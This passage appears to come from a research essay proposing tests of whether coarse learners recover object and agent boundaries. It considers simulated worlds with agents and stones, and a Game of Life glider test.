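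Some boundaries will be too small for a coarse learner to represent. Researchers can then test whether the decoder recovers a number describing the whole object, such as the amount of food an agent holds. If it recovers the number but not the outline, the learner has reduced the boundary to a few numbers. If swapping two agents leaves a learner's record unchanged, that learner can't represent them as individuals.

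Stakenborg's prediction of different sets of concepts would gain support if all ten networks at one resolution found the same grouping and networks at another resolution failed to recover it from records that contained the necessary information. If the records lacked that information, the failure would show only that the instrument was too coarse.

The coarsest learners would also need much longer simulations. They receive only 16 numbers per frame and one frame every 1,000 steps, so collecting 10,000 frames takes ten million steps. Otherwise, a learner might miss a boundary simply because it had too little data.

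A more serious weakness is that the programmer puts the stones and agents into the world. A second test could use the Game of Life, in which one rule about neighbouring cells determines which cells are live and no objects are defined. Some patterns still behave like objects, such as the glider, which has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If a learner records every fourth step, its data show a fixed shape that moves. If it records only the number of live cells in blocks eight cells wide, they show a count of five passing from block to block about every 32 steps. Gliders don't pursue goals, so this test could cover the boundaries of objects but not those of agents.
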